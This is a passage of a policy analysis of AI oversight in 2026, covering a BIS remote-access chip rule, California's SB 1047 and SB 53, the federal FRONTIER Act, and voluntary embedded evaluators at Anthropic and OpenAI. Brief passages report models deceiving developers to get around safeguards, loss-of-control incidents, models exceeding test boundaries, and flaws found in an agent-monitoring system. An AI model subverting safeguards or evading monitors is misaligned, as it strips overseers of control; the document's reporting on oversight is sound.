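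Lau and colleagues report that the White House had shared draft standards with the leading developers by 27 July, but it had not published them by the end of the month. Companies could comment on the terms of their own monitoring before the public could read them. A future president could also drop the framework as easily as Trump dropped the 2023 order.

### The interim rule of November 2026

Commerce's next measure was a binding interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it came into force on 19 November 2026, three days after BIS filed it for public inspection. The rule addresses Chinese companies' use of rented computing power abroad, which chip tracking can't detect.

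A supplier now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows that a foreign data centre will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power, which equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work between them.

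The rule also creates new flows of information:

- Suppliers must keep records of how foreign data centres check who owns or controls their customers. If a data centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence. Recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt, but their suppliers must send BIS monthly reports.
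- Data centres that already provide significant computing power to companies from restricted countries have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue, which puts the deadline at 17 February 2027.

The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously said its export rules didn't cover providing computing power as a service. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote access, which Congress hasn't passed. A company that sued could argue that BIS would not have asked for a power it already had. BIS says its 2023 ban on exporting chips "for an entity" in China already covered rented computing, a position that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains with some scepticism. Enacting the Remote Access Security Act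 could settle much of this argument, so supporters of the interim rule have a reason to keep working on the bill.

The administration was also divided. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale sees this as evidence of a split over whether to issue it. If BIS was reluctant, it may grant licences generously or give enforcement a low priority, although its statement doesn't show that it will.

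An earlier chip rule showed how White House review can block a rule. BIS submitted a final rule for review on 26 February 2026 to replace parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, then withdrew it on 13 March, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026). The withdrawal required no public vote, and the blog could not explain it.

The June order and the November rule leave much of the 2023 plan without a replacement. Under the interim rule, BIS learns about chips and who rents them abroad, but not what a developer trains or the results of its safety tests. Because the rule applies to exports, it also seems to miss foreign customers who rent chips inside the United States. The dormant cloud proposal would have covered them. The June framework may give officials access to models, but only if developers agree.

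### How committee jurisdiction slows a statute

Congress could restore mandatory reports, but AI involves subjects handled by different committees. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American AI Act covered research funding, cybersecurity, school curricula, workforce programmes and safety rules for the largest models. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill. The sponsors split it into 11 bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject.

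If each of eight committees independently had an 80 per cent chance of approving its part of a bill, the chance that all eight would approve is 0.8^8, or about 17 per cent. A bill that needed only one committee's approval would have an 80 per cent chance of clearing that stage. These figures are invented, committees influence each other, and the Speaker can set deadlines for some of them, but fewer referrals still improve a bill's chances.

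Splitting the package got several research and technology bills through the House Science Committee in July. The monitoring provisions, which went into the FRONTIER Act, moved more slowly. The Act would require developers to report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations, which are licensed private bodies that audit compliance. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in the Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, and in mid-September Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November. He said Congress could recombine the pieces for a vote in December. But the combined package would face the opponents of every piece, and this could delay the popular research bills until Congress agrees on the contested ones.

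By mid-September none of the bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress doesn't enact before its term ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trahan may then go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her November changes to the FRONTIER Act.

One remedy would be a select committee on AI, which could develop a broad bill in one place. Hakeem Jeffries, whom Democrats expect to make Speaker in January, declined in October to rule it out, though some incoming chairs oppose it. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee with the House, but on 1 December he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position on it, according to Lau and colleagues. A select committee that could only hold hearings and write reports would help less, because the existing committees would still control the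 bills.

A sponsor can avoid some of these disputes by attaching a narrower measure to the defence bill. The version of the bill that the House passed in July would create an AI incident and vulnerability reporting programme throughout the Pentagon, with protection for whistleblowers. This suits a defence bill because the Pentagon would do the reporting. A reporting duty on every frontier developer would be harder to attach, since the Energy and Commerce Committee could object that the subject is in its jurisdiction.

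### Why a rule can exist without operating

The AI Diffusion Rule was on the books for 22 months but was never enforced, and a lack of political will was enough to cause that. Even a government that wants a rule to work can fail because it lacks staff, money or access.

The number of staff a rule needs depends on how many cases arrive and how long each takes. Suppose 200 data centres apply for licences under the interim rule, each application takes 40 hours to review, and one official can work 450 hours before the 90-day deadline. BIS would need 200 × 40 / 450, or about 18 officials reviewing applications full-time. With nine, half the applications would still be waiting at the deadline. These numbers are hypothetical, but BIS already has too few investigators to follow up every suspicious chip sale, and the rule also gives it customer records and monthly reports to check. The 5,000 hours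 in its 2024 estimate covered companies' time but left out the time officials would need to read the answers.

A sponsor should therefore ask for funding along with the reporting duty. An unfunded reporting law competes with the agency's existing work for money every year, and a hostile Congress can weaken it without repealing it by cutting the agency's budget. Fees can make an agency less dependent on the annual budget. In July 2026 the administration was considering an AI watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates US brokers and is funded by fees from its members. Member fees would give the watchdog steadier funding but make it depend on the companies it monitors.

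Access is a particular problem for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models. CAISI works through partnerships with developers, so it needs their cooperation to see an unreleased model. Its director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and the head of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took over temporarily while looking for a successor. An acting director can continue CAISI's tests but has less standing in a dispute with a developer or another agency. CAISI's role in the June framework is also uncertain, because the National Security Agency runs the classified tests and NIST is only one of the agencies consulted.

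The Megaspeed case shows that enforcement can stall even after an agency has found a suspect and assigned investigators. The New York Times reported that Commerce agents investigated the company for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. It restricted exports to Megaspeed only in November 2026, after the scandal. This doesn't prove that Nvidia stopped the investigation.

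Even a well-informed agency may make little use of what it learns. Licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November showed that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped by then. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, which the Pentagon now lists as a Chinese military company. Commerce had the applications and knew who the buyers were, so the dispute was over its judgement, not a lack of reports. The 2024 survey of developers is harder to assess, because the answers are confidential and outsiders can't tell whether any decision depended on them.

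### How to tell whether a rule is operating

An observer without access to confidential reports can look for several signs:

- The agency has published a form and instructions, and the first deadline has passed without an extension.
- It has a permanent head, filled posts and a budget line for the work.
- It publishes how many reports or licence applications it receives and how long they take to process.
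- Companies describe follow-up questions, rejected reports or inspections.
- It has refused a licence to, or penalised, a company large enough to fight back.
- A later decision, such as a warning or a revised threshold, relies on the information collected.

The last two are the most convincing because they are hard to produce with paperwork alone. A penalty may take years, though, so its absence in the first few months means little. A public promise not to enforce the rule is strong evidence to the contrary.

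The interim rule will get an early test on 17 February 2027, the deadline for existing data centres with Chinese customers to have licences. If BIS publishes figures for approvals and refusals soon afterwards, that would be good evidence that it is running the system. If it extends the deadline or releases no figures, observers should lower their estimate of how much monitoring is taking place, even though the rule is still in force.

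## What sponsors concede to get a law passed

A sponsor usually has to give up parts of a bill to get it past everyone who can block it. In California, state senator Scott Wiener got a bill on frontier AI, SB 1047, through the legislature in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, which required much less.

### California's vetoed bill and its successor

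SB 1047 would have held developers responsible for catastrophic harm, while SB 53 mainly requires them to describe how they manage that risk and to report serious incidents.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | SB 53 (signed September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Same computing threshold; the heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
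| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and give it to the attorney general | Publish it and follow it |
| Outside audits | Yearly, from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down models they control | None |
| Liability | The attorney general could sue over harm or an imminent threat | None for the harm itself |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
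| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees and contractors | Protection mainly for employees who work on catastrophic risk |
| Cloud providers | Must check customers who could train a covered model | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, 30 per cent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

For a developer that spent $1 billion on computing power for a model, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation. But the smaller fine is easier to impose, because the state doesn't have to show harm or an imminent threat.

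Much of Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed SB 1047 (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Meta, Google and several Democratic members of Congress from California also opposed it. The bill worried smaller companies because it covered anyone who spent $10 million or more modifying a covered model (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). Anthropic asked for changes and later said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

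Wiener had made large concessions before the veto. In August 2024 he dropped a proposed state agency and criminal penalties for false statements to it, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred.

In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected to a threshold based on a model's cost and computing power instead of its actual risks. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". The blogger thezvi replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the state has to make developers build such systems safely, because nobody can enforce limits on their use afterwards.

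SB 53 kept the computing threshold that Newsom had objected to when he vetoed SB 1047, and added a revenue test, so its heaviest duties apply to even fewer companies. He signed it anyway, which suggests that the threshold was not the main obstacle. He may have found a size threshold more acceptable in a law about disclosure, but a sponsor who had addressed only the objection in his veto message would have changed the wrong provision.

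SB 53 began in January 2025 as a placeholder, and in late February Wiener filled it with whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster. In June, experts Newsom had appointed published a report that recommended public disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside assessment of risks, and warned against relying on training compute alone. Wiener then added disclosure and incident-reporting duties to the bill, so he could present them as following advice the governor had asked for.

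An intermediate version of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but the final version did not. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed, though some industry groups still opposed it. The law Newsom signed makes major AI companies disclose their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*). Because Wiener dropped the liability, shutdown and audit provisions together, and also had the support of the expert report, the comparison can't show which change mattered most.

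### Whether California strengthened the law

On 9 September 2026, less than a year after signing SB 53, Newsom signed two bills on AI audits. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. An analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee distinguished audits for compliance with state law from audits against an "advanced safety standard". A state agency would choose organisations with proven expertise.

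Supporters of modest first laws can cite this as progress, since SB 53 left out audits and California now has a way to approve auditors. But neither new law appears to require developers to hire an auditor, and SB 53 still doesn't. Making audits mandatory would take another law, though opponents could no longer object that the state has no standards for auditors.

The new laws are also weak evidence that SB 53 led to stronger ones. The California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization (2025) was already analysing AB 1405 in July 2025, more than two months before Newsom signed SB 53. Recent events may also have helped the new laws pass. In Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, McNerney pointed to new evidence that week of threats from AI agents and to inaction in Washington, rather than presenting SB 813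 simply as the next step after SB 53.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The federal FRONTIER Act is more demanding than SB 53, but Congress has not passed it. The bill that Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July differs in several ways from their June draft of the Great American AI Act.

| Provision | June discussion draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
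| Outside checks | A licensed verifier every six months | A yearly audit; the largest developers also need a licensed verifier |
| Overseer | CAISI | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| If safeguards are inadequate | No clear consequence | Commerce can restrict a model in an emergency |
| Whistleblowers | Limited protection | No specific protection |
| State laws displaced | Those "specifically regulating" model development | Those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
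| Duration of preemption | Three years | No end date |

Unlike the June draft, the July bill has a spending test that would cover a start-up that had spent $2 billion on AI development in three years but earned only $100 million. The strictest duties apply to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require every company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred. These incidents include stolen model weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards in a way that raises catastrophic risk. If people are in imminent danger, the company would have to alert law enforcement within 24 hours. Developers in the middle and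 top tiers would also have to publish a safety framework and send the government a summary of risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

Independent verification organisations would judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are good enough. The cycle has five steps:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time.
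2. The developer has 14 days to say how it will fix any problems.
3. The verifier has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those fixes are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the under secretary a response that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.
5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk at any point, it refers the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

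Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for letting licensed verifiers assess safeguards rather than writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, which supports independent verification, also likes that the government could revoke a verifier's licence. Licensing is important because developers would still choose their own verifiers. The bill requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, but it shields them from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm from models they have assessed.

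Most violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million per day, so a report that was 30 days late could cost up to $30 million. SB 53 has the same $1 million maximum but doesn't multiply it by the number of days. Violating an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to up to ten years in prison.

An emergency order would let the commerce secretary restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding of imminent risk. The developer could request a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order.

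This power would also give developers some protection, because the bill makes it the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. In June 2026 the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), this in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public, without due process. A developer that fears another such decision may prefer a formal power with deadlines and hearings.

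### Preemption as the price

Obernolte wanted preemption, and Trahan wanted binding duties on developers. Bullock recounts that Obernolte had earlier supported blocking most state AI laws without putting much in their place, and that he tried for months to find a Democratic partner. Trahan told Hendrix that she would accept preemption "only if we're setting the strongest possible federal standard".

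Preemption appeals to companies because it would give them one set of rules. Obernolte argued in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* that nobody wants 50 different state requirements for every product. Two technology trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the June draft. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) described the draft's preemption as a compromise on scope and duration, compared with a broader Republican proposal.

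Several groups rejected that compromise:

- The AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, opposed any preemption of states' authority over AI development, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.
- Public Citizen and Public Knowledge, two consumer advocacy groups, also criticised the preemption clause.
- Chip Roy, a conservative Republican congressman, called federal preemption a "non-starter", as Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported.
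- The White House wanted preemption but disliked strict duties on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). It was pursuing a different package in the Senate that combined preemption with child-safety and other rules, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

Preemption of state laws won the sponsors some industry support, but it lost them Democratic and union support and did not win over the White House or all Republicans. An earlier attempt to block state laws had failed in the Senate by 99 votes to 1.

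The sponsors narrowed the bill's preemption of state law in July. Bullock had warned that courts would probably read the June wording broadly and strike down laws unrelated to catastrophic risk. For example, he thought it would almost certainly displace a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. He suggested that most AI safety groups would accept or at least tolerate a "one-to-one" exchange, in which Congress displaced state rules only where it created equivalent federal ones. The July bill comes close to this by limiting preemption to disclosure, outside checks and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53 and the New York and Illinois frontier laws as the targets of this preemption.

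But the July bill also dropped the three-year limit on preemption, which Trahan had defended in June as a way to force Congress to review the law. The June draft's transparency and audit duties would also have expired after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill makes both the duties and the preemption permanent.

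Another objection is that preemption would start immediately while the market for verifiers would take years to develop, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, developers would not need a published safety framework until the end of 2027. Commerce would have until late June 2027 to write the rules for licensing verifiers, and the largest developers would have at least a year after the first licence to hire one. For much of this time, the state duties could be gone before the federal ones applied. A clause keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement was operating would close the gap.

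Trahan's November rewrite, which Obernolte had not accepted, would override only state laws weaker than the federal law. According to Lau and colleagues, it would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. By then the July version had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

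The rewrite removes most of what preemption offered industry, because a company operating nationwide would have to follow any stricter state rule instead of a single standard. This version should be easier for Democrats and unions to support, but the new Democratic majorities still need Republican votes in the Senate and a president's signature.

### Which provisions tend to survive

Both California bills and both versions of the federal proposal include published safety plans and incident reports. These cost developers relatively little, and several large companies published safety plans before SB 53 required them to. Disclosure also leaves decisions about a model to its developer.

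Liability provisions have fared worse. SB 53 left out the ones in SB 1047, and the July federal bill penalises companies for breaking its rules but doesn't create a general right to sue a developer for catastrophic harm. Neither SB 53 nor the July bill includes SB 1047's checks on cloud customers.

Some provisions that sponsors dropped later returned. SB 53 does not require outside audits, but the federal proposal does. The July bill restores the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which SB 53 had relaxed to 15 days. The shutdown duty returned in a different form that lets the government order restrictions instead of requiring every developer to build a shutdown capability in advance.

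Whistleblower protection survived in SB 53 and was in the June draft, but Americans for Responsible Innovation found no route for whistleblowers in the July bill. The bill lets anyone confidentially report an incident to the under secretary, but that provision doesn't protect an employee from being fired for reporting. The sponsors had divided the draft into several bills, so the absence of whistleblower protection from this one doesn't prove that they traded it for votes.

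These patterns rest on very few cases. Only SB 53 and the two California audit laws passed, and the federal texts are still proposals. The cases also aren't independent, because parts of the June draft, as Bullock notes, copied SB 53's disclosure rules almost word for word. The overlap between those two texts is therefore partly the result of copying. A sponsor can use the pattern to guess which provisions will attract opposition, but four texts are too few to estimate reliably how likely any one provision is to survive.

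### Whether to accept a weak law

Supporters of partial laws argue that governments need practice before they can regulate AI well. Bullock argues that if AI creates a serious national security problem within a few years, the federal government will probably have to handle it, and it can't build the necessary expertise in a few days or months. A modest law would give an agency staff, information and legal powers that it could use when political support increased. Even an agency that was reluctant at first would leave its successors with a working legal basis.

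SB 53 offers some support for this view, because federal sponsors borrowed its language and then added stronger oversight. But the more ambitious SB 1047 may also have helped, even though it failed, by making SB 53 easier to pass. Its veto led to the expert report, and a co-sponsor quoted by the Office of Sen. Scott Wiener said the bill had inspired a national movement.

Opponents of partial laws argue that political attention is scarce. After passing a weak law, legislators can tell voters that they have acted, and companies can oppose further rules until it is clear how the first ones work. Newsom's warning about a false sense of security can also apply to disclosure laws. Bullock reports that xAI complied with SB 53 by publishing a short, general safety framework, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more detail.

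Preemption makes this objection much stronger, because a weak federal law can prevent stronger state laws, while a weak state law leaves Congress and other states free to go further. Although Bullock favours a federal framework, he considered the June draft harmful on balance because it could lock in rules from 2026 as the risks grew. The July bill adds to this concern by letting the under secretary raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, the agency could not extend the law to those models without Congress.

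A rough calculation shows when the partial law is worth accepting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full law is worth 100 points and a partial law 30. The full bill has a 15 per cent chance of passing now and the partial bill 60 per cent. If neither passes, there is a 20 per cent chance of a full law later. Let s be the chance that legislators later turn the partial law into a full one.

Full bill: 0.15 × 100 + 0.85 × 0.2 × 100 = 32

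Partial bill: 0.6 × (30 + 70s) + 0.4 × 0.2 × 100 = 26 + 42s

The partial bill is better if s is above about 14 per cent, so it can be the right choice even if it makes a full law slightly less likely later.

If existing state laws are worth 20 points and either federal law would preempt them, the partial law adds only 10 points and the full law 80. The full bill is then worth 25.6 points and the partial bill 12.4 + 42s. The partial bill is worth pursuing only if it makes a later full law considerably more likely, with s above about 31 per cent.

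Nobody has a good estimate of s yet. The best evidence would come from comparing similar states with and without a first law, to see which later adopted stronger duties. That comparison could still mislead, because states that pass a first law may already be more willing to regulate. Records of how legislators reached their decisions would help. If legislators cited incident reports filed under the first law when they strengthened it, that would support the foothold argument. If companies defeated stronger bills by pointing to their compliance with the first law, that would support the argument that it set a ceiling.

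SB 53 will provide some of this evidence, because California's Office of Emergency Services must produce yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, starting in January 2027. Wiener will be a member of Congress by then. He has proposed independently verified federal safety standards and fines for violating them, which both go beyond the law he got through in California.

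## When companies adopt monitoring without a law

Several large developers published safety plans before SB 53 required them to. In autumn 2026, two of them also agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Such an arrangement can start within weeks, but the company can usually end it as quickly.

### Why a company might agree or refuse

Outside testers may find a fault before it causes an accident. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits government testers with finding security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. A good report can also reassure customers, and an insurer may charge less for a risk that someone independent has examined. Employees who worry about safety may be more willing to stay. A company may also hope that acting voluntarily will make legislators feel less need to pass a law.

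The costs can be large. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluating AI models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. Evaluators also take up researchers' time, and a bad result can delay a release.

The risk to trade secrets is greater when evaluators also work for a company's rivals. METR, which evaluates models for several developers, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models and later probed its public systems. It believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Tests can also cause incidents. OpenAI (2026) reported the same month that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries in tests at two outside partners.

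As with compulsory audits, the findings can help people who sue the company. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### When one company's choice depends on another's

A delay costs a company more if its rivals aren't delayed too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitoring saves a firm 3 points by preventing accidents and costs it 1, for a net gain of 2. If only firm A accepts monitoring, it releases its products later and loses customers worth 4 points, which leaves it at 3 − 1 − 4 = −2. Firm B wins those customers but gains only 1 point, because it has to cut its prices to attract them.

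| | Firm B accepts monitoring | Firm B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A accepts monitoring | A: +2, B: +2 | A: −2, B: +1 |
| Firm A refuses | A: +1, B: −2 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If B accepts, A does better by accepting too, with 2 points instead of 1. If B refuses, A does better by refusing. When A has to decide first, and thinks B will accept with probability p, it should accept if

2p − 2(1 − p) > p

which holds when p is above two-thirds. A public pledge by B can therefore change A's decision without any law, as long as A believes it.

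A pledge may not be enough if a firm gains more by refusing monitoring. If B gained 3 points from A's customers instead of 1, each firm would do better by refusing, no matter what the other did, although both would prefer mutual monitoring to none. A penalty of more than 1 point for refusing would give a firm reason to keep accepting monitoring as long as its rival did. A law is the most obvious way to impose that penalty.

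Anthropic committed to outside evaluators before its main rivals did. It may have expected them to follow, or it may gain enough from a reputation for safety to make going first worthwhile.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator works inside a company with access similar to an employee's. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting such evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment and promised "employee-like access".

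The companies were slower to agree on what evaluators could publish. Both had sought significant control over publication because they feared trade secrets would leak, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, published by CNA. Anthropic then became more open in the talks, and on 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to its internal systems.

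On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms are among the most detailed and can be compared with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models try to subvert their safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Internal systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams can use | Material on agreed models, periods and questions; no access to Slack, the staff messaging system |
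| Staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | Employees approved by OpenAI; it must know before Apollo has substantive talks with others |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
| Publication | No company veto; redactions only in narrow categories set in advance | Own conclusions, but OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |

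Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable.

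The other three agreements are also narrow. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is smaller than METR proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests of whether models behave as intended, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi compares this to contract work and notes that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

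Some of the strongest critics have a dispute with the company. Three safety researchers accused OpenAI of retreating from Altman's pledge after it dismissed them. Mother Jones questioned the assessors' independence, and its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. But the published terms support the critics' main point, because an ordinary employee doesn't need approval to talk to most colleagues. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce's second assessment, planned for early 2027, will be an early test of whether the relationships deepen. It should include how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether to release a model.

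Anthropic had therefore largely carried out its pledge by early December, though only one evaluator had the highest level of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish its findings. OpenAI had carried out part of its own pledge.

Outside review can change what a company publishes. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models posed little risk through automating AI research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version to reflect METR's updated review. METR later published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. The first came five days after Anthropic announced the new access, so METR had probably begun the work under earlier terms.

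OpenAI also expanded the system that monitors its own agents after the Hugging Face incident. This internal monitoring doesn't inform outsiders, but METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, each sent a researcher to test the system between 21 July and 11 August. They found several weaknesses. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its working safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary with redactions that the evaluators couldn't disclose. Apollo will now examine whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to subvert its safeguards.

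### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to four layers of control, whose wording The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces:

1. Internal controls would monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking into other systems.
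2. An internal team would check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator would assess the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board would receive the reports and oversee the repairs.

The Accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. It also doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so two companies could both comply after very different audits. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asked who audits the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and could gain business from stricter requirements.

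CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the White House announced the first deadlines on 3 December. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the end of January. An outsider can check whether a company has hired an auditor by the deadline, but that alone won't show what the auditor may see or publish.

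OpenAI presented its four agreements as support for its commitments under the Accord and, according to thezvi, did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. The agreements could plausibly comply with the Accord but fail to meet the pledge, because the Accord doesn't require employee-level access. A signatory can promise more than the Accord requires, as Nvidia did when it made some customers use its tracking tool.

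### Whether companies keep their promises

The most systematic evidence concerns an earlier set of White House commitments from 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments, divided into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched for information the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

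The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. Apple joined only in July 2024, so it had much less time than the others to publish evidence. A low score also doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. The companies had not agreed to publish evidence for most of the commitments, so they may have done more than they disclosed.

Companies scored 92 per cent on average for marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because those that made no such systems received the points automatically. Scores for protecting model weights averaged 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies received zero. The paper also gives that average as 22.9 per cent, but if the other five companies scored at most 66.7 per cent, the average could be no higher than 20.8 per cent (5 × 66.7 / 16).

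On the indicators closest to monitoring, compliance varied with the type of information. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing non-public information with the government. Forecasters should therefore expect companies to comply better with promises that also serve as marketing.

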